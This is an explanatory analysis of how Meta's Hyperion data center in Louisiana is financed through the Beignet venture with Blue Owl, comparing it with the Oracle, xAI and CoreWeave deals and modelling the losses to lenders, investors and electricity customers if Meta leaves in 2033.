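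Weaker borrowers had a harder time. CleanSpark, which is developing another data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Having Meta as a tenant is evidently not enough to make a loan cheap. The two ventures also benefited from Meta's guarantee, its promise to cover overruns and the size of its partners.

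### Who is paying for a bigger Hyperion?

Two weeks before it announced the El Paso venture, Meta said it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts at a cost of more than $50 billion. Meta alone owns the expansion, according to Quartz (2026), so the venture with Blue Owl still covers only the first $27 billion.

That leaves at least $23 billion for Meta to fund. It has not announced a separate borrower for the work, so the money will presumably come from its own cash, share sales and ordinary bonds. Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) reports that Meta sold another $15 billion of bonds in early November. The final cost could be much higher than $50 billion, because the first 2 gigawatts cost $13.5 billion each, and $23 billion for 3 more would be less than $8 billion each.

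Meta has not put the expansion into a venture, which suggests that it does not always prefer to keep data centers off its balance sheet. It may still move the expansion into one later, as it did with the first phase.

The expansion could help or hurt Beignet's lenders. It ties Meta more closely to the site, which makes Meta more likely to renew its leases. But if Meta ends up with too much space, it can hand back the buildings it rents and move into the ones it owns next door. A new tenant would then have to share the site with Meta, and perhaps compete with it for power.

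### Three other ways to divide the risk

Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave all depend on borrowing tied to particular sites, chips or customers. But the technology company in each of these deals makes a different set of promises from Meta's at Hyperion.

| | Who owes the lenders | What the user of the computing owes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Beignet | Meta owes four years of rent, plus any payment under its guarantee |
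| Oracle's leased sites | The developers' companies | Oracle owes rent to the developers |
| xAI's chips | A separate company that buys the chips | xAI owes rent on the chips |
| CoreWeave's loans | CoreWeave's subsidiaries | Meta owes CoreWeave for computing it receives |

Oracle rents data centers and sells the computing to customers such as OpenAI. City AM mentions a $38 billion package of loans linked to that partnership. The developers owe the loans, and Oracle owes the developers rent and must earn much of it from OpenAI. Oracle and Meta both borrow directly and also use data centers financed through other entities, although Capacity contrasts Oracle's direct borrowing of about $43 billion in its 2026 financial year with Meta's use of separate entities. Meta had more than $80 billion of ordinary debt by September 2026, and Oracle relies heavily on leased sites.

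Oracle has less room for error, since S&P has cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. In September 2026, Oracle sent a notice to STACK Infrastructure, the Blue Owl company developing a campus that Oracle is leasing in New Mexico, seeking to defer payments if the campus isn't ready in 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*. Oracle cited force majeure, meaning events outside a party's control, and said that such notices do not by themselves establish a delay, but $18 billion of loans linked to the campus were trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Beignet's lenders reportedly avoid the risk that a construction delay will defer rent, because Meta's rent for Hyperion has a fixed start date.

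xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion through an entity that borrowed against Nvidia chips, City AM reported. The lenders can take the chips if the rent stops, but chips lose value much faster than buildings. The loans therefore have to be repaid sooner. In a similar deal with a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, repays a twentieth of the chips' cost every quarter, so it pays for them in five years.

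Unlike Meta, SpaceX has the debt from its chip leases with another firm, Valor Equity Partners, on its balance sheet. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX reports $12.9 billion of debt for them because they would have been finance leases, so the transfer of the chips did not count as a sale. Meta had to pass the same test at Hyperion. Using a separate borrower therefore does not guarantee that the debt will stay off a company's balance sheet.

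CoreWeave buys chips, installs them in rented buildings and sells the computing. Its subsidiaries borrow against contracts with particular customers. One $8.5 billion loan, signed in March 2026, reportedly relies on contracts with Meta, and in late November CoreWeave was preparing another of about $4.5 billion. It expected to pay 7% to 7.5% interest on the new loan, while its bonds due in 2031 were yielding 17.9%. Lenders evidently consider loans backed by Meta's payments much safer than CoreWeave's bonds.

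But Meta has promised less here than at Hyperion. Under the contract CoreWeave has filed, Meta pays for services it receives, and it can recover prepayments if a delay outside CoreWeave's control lasts long enough. If CoreWeave fails to deliver, Meta can stop paying, and the lenders are left with the chips and whatever cash the subsidiary holds. CoreWeave itself doesn't guarantee the March loan, though it guarantees most of the others.

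CoreWeave's customer contracts usually run for four or five years, but its building leases run for 12 to 15. When the contracts end, CoreWeave must find new customers or pay the rent itself. Hyperion has a similar mismatch, but Meta's guarantee helps to cover it.

### What happens if Meta leaves in 2033?

Suppose demand for computing falls and Meta declines to renew any of its Hyperion leases in mid-2033. Under the repayment schedule used so far, Beignet owes $24.2 billion. An appraiser values the campus at $12 billion, less than half its development cost. The guarantee threshold has fallen to $26 billion, an invented figure, so Meta owes the $14 billion difference under the guarantee.

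By then, Meta will have put about $5.7 billion into the venture, and Blue Owl's funds will have put about $2.75 billion, the middle of the reported range, into Beignet. The table assumes that bondholders are paid first and that the owners split the rest 80-20.

| | Campus sells for $12 billion | Campus sells for $9 billion | Campus sells for $9 billion, and Meta can pay only half its bill |
|---|---|---|---|
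| Meta's guarantee payment | $14 billion | $14 billion | $7 billion |
| Money available | $26 billion | $23 billion | $16 billion |
| Bondholders' loss | $0 | $1.2 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Blue Owl's funds' loss | $1.3 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Meta's loss | $19.3 billion | $19.7 billion | $12.7 billion |

In the second column, Meta bears more than four-fifths of the combined loss. Meta's loss includes the guarantee payment and its stake in the venture, but not the rent or the servers, which would lose value in a slump wherever Meta put them.

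If the campus sells for $9 billion, Blue Owl's funds would lose their whole investment, though they would have received some income from the rent since 2029. The Journal reported that the guarantee would protect their investment too. For that to be true, the threshold would have to be higher than $26 billion in the first column and higher still in the second, where the campus sells for less than its appraised value.

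In the second column, the bondholders lose about 5% of what Beignet still owes them. Even if they got everything back, early repayment would cost them the remaining interest, which matters most to anyone who paid $1.10 per dollar of face value.

Meta could put off the $14 billion bill by renewing its lease. If it stayed until 2037, when the threshold might be $22 billion, and the campus were still worth $12 billion, it would pay $12.3 billion in rent and then $10 billion under the guarantee. Leaving in 2033 would cost $8.3 billion less. But Meta might stay if it could use some of the buildings or rent out the computing, or if it hoped prices would recover.

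### What if Meta itself is in trouble?

A $14 billion payment is large, but Meta's operations generated that much cash about every six weeks in 2025. A fall in demand for AI computing wouldn't necessarily hurt its advertising business, and cheaper computing could even help it. The outcomes in the table's third column would require a much worse event, such as a collapse in advertising while Meta still owes hundreds of billions of dollars under other contracts.

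The lenders' protections would then fail together, because Meta provides nearly all of them. The campus would probably also be hard to sell, because Meta, having spent so heavily on data centers, would be leaving many at once. In the table, halving Meta's payment raises the bondholders' loss from 5% to 34% of the remaining debt.

If Meta went bankrupt, US law would allow it to abandon the lease and would limit how much the landlord could claim for the remaining rent. A court might have to decide whether that limit also applied to Meta's guarantee of the building's value. Beignet's lenders would still have an advantage over Meta's ordinary bondholders, because they could recover money from a sale of the campus as well as from a claim on Meta. The danger would be greatest before 2029, while the campus is unfinished and Meta is managing the work.

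### Whose money is at risk?

Pimco, the largest lender, and BlackRock mostly invest money for clients such as pension funds, insurers and people who save through bond funds, so those clients would bear most of the losses. If Pimco's clients still owned about $17 billion of the original issue, their share of the $8.2 billion loss in the third column would be about $5.1 billion.

Blue Owl's funds also invest mainly clients' money, so those clients would bear most of any loss on the equity. Blue Owl itself would lose fees and probably some of its reputation.

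BlackRock has several roles in Meta's data center deals. Its clients own Hyperion bonds, its funds own most of the El Paso campus, and Meta has agreed to rent a site in Pennsylvania from a developer that BlackRock owns, according to Quartz. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that BlackRock owns the buildings, lends the money and collects the rent. Each investment may involve different clients, but a problem at Meta could affect all of them.

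Electricity customers in Louisiana could lose too. According to Lake (2026), in *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*, the energy company Entergy is building 10 power plants and 240 miles of transmission lines for Hyperion. Meta has agreed to pay for them, but it may leave the campus in 2033, and the plants could outlast its tenancy. In January 2026, the environmental law group Earthjustice asked state regulators to investigate whether the Blue Owl deal had weakened customers' protection, but the regulators declined in February. The risk to customers depends on Meta's contract with Entergy, which is separate from its leases, so Meta might still have to pay for the power after leaving the campus.

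### Is Meta hiding $420 billion of debt?

Hyperion often appears as an example in much larger estimates of what technology companies owe. The Nikkei study found $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at five companies, including $420 billion at Meta. The investment bank Needham's figure for Meta was $628 billion.

The first figure matches Meta's own accounts. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its March accounts, Meta listed $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun and $237.67 billion of other contracts it could not cancel, for a total of $420.55 billion. Needham's figure probably covers the same kinds of commitments three months later. Subtracting from it the leases that had not begun by June leaves $349 billion for other contracts, about halfway between the March and September figures.

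| Billions of dollars | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | 182.9 | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Other contracts | 237.7 | 349 (implied by Needham's total) | 454.5 |
| **Total** | **420.6** | **628** | **810.2** |

The estimates therefore seem to differ mainly because Meta signed so many contracts in between. Moody's total of $969 billion for the same five companies is lower than Nikkei's because it counts only leases.

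These commitments are real, but most aren't debt in the way Beignet's bonds are. A landlord that has promised Meta a building must deliver it before Meta owes most of the rent, and a supplier must provide the electricity, servers or headsets. If either fails to do so, Meta can usually keep its money. Many of the purchases are also ordinary running costs, which companies don't normally record before they receive the goods.

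The totals also combine payments due many years apart. Meta's future leases start between 2026 and 2036, and some last 30 years. If the $355.7 billion were spread evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about $238 billion when the leases began, at a discount rate of 5.5%. Adding up several companies' commitments can also count the same computing twice. If one of the five companies rents a building and sells the computing in it to another, the total includes both the rent and the purchase.

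Some purchase contracts work much like loans. CoreWeave borrows against Meta's promise to buy computing, so Meta's contract supports debt that appears only in CoreWeave's accounts. If Meta no longer needs the computing, it must still pay for whatever CoreWeave makes available.

The totals also appear to leave out some of Meta's largest possible costs, since neither its two guarantees nor the rent for later lease terms is a fixed commitment. The guarantees started at about $41 billion together. When Youssef Squali asked about these obligations in July, Susan Li replied that Meta could reassess its needs every four years and that the value of the backstop falls over time, according to Meta's (2026) transcript. Both points are true, but the campus will probably also lose value as it ages, and the falling backstop reduces Meta's risk only if the campus's value falls more slowly.

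### Could these deals cause a wider crisis?

Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell told City AM that leverage, complexity and opacity help fuel bubbles, an argument he took from the risk expert Richard Bookstaber. Hyperion has all three. Beignet has little equity, there are two companies between the lenders and Meta's rent, and the contracts are private.

Matthew Mish, a strategist at UBS, was more worried about the pace of borrowing. AI-related debt was growing by roughly $100 billion a quarter, which he said "would make anyone familiar with credit cycles raise an eyebrow", Capacity reported. 李 cites Bank of America data showing that companies sold $270 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 by early July, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. Guarantees may also be spreading. Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion, about nine times the size of Meta's at Hyperion,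 to help finance a data center project in Ohio with OpenAI.

Capacity also warned that bonds maturing in the late 2040s are financing sites whose chips last three to five years. This criticism applies less to Hyperion than to xAI's deal, because Beignet's money doesn't pay for chips. The lenders' main concern is whether Meta or anyone else will want to put new chips in the buildings when the old ones wear out.

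Matt Britzman countered such warnings by pointing to the companies' cash flows. In February 2026, he expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend over $600 billion on capital projects that year and to bring in nearly $700 billion from their operations. He also noted that cloud companies could still rent out six-year-old Nvidia chips, a sign of strong demand for computing.

This is good evidence that Meta can pay its rent, but it is less reassuring about how long the spending can continue. By Britzman's own figures, capital projects would use more than 85% of the four companies' operating cash. By the third quarter, Meta was spending more than its operations brought in. Strong demand in 2026 also doesn't establish what Hyperion will be worth in 2033.

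Beignet's bonds last as long as Meta can rent the campus, so nervous investors can sell them to one another but can't demand their money back early. Comparisons with 2008 miss this important difference. Many of the entities that failed in 2007 had bought long-term assets with short-term loans, and collapsed when lenders refused to renew the loans. Funds that hold Beignet's bonds could still have to sell at low prices if their own clients withdrew money.

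A slump would be more dangerous if it hit many campuses at once. A buyer that got Hyperion for $9 billion could charge much lower rent than a landlord that had paid full price, which would reduce the value of other data centers, including El Paso. If El Paso's value fell by the same proportion as Hyperion's appraisal, to about $6.2 billion, and its threshold was $12 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe another $5.8 billion, bringing its guarantee payments to almost $20 billion. Meta could probably afford that if its advertising business held up. Oracle, which already has the lowest investment-grade rating, would find a bill that size much harder to pay.
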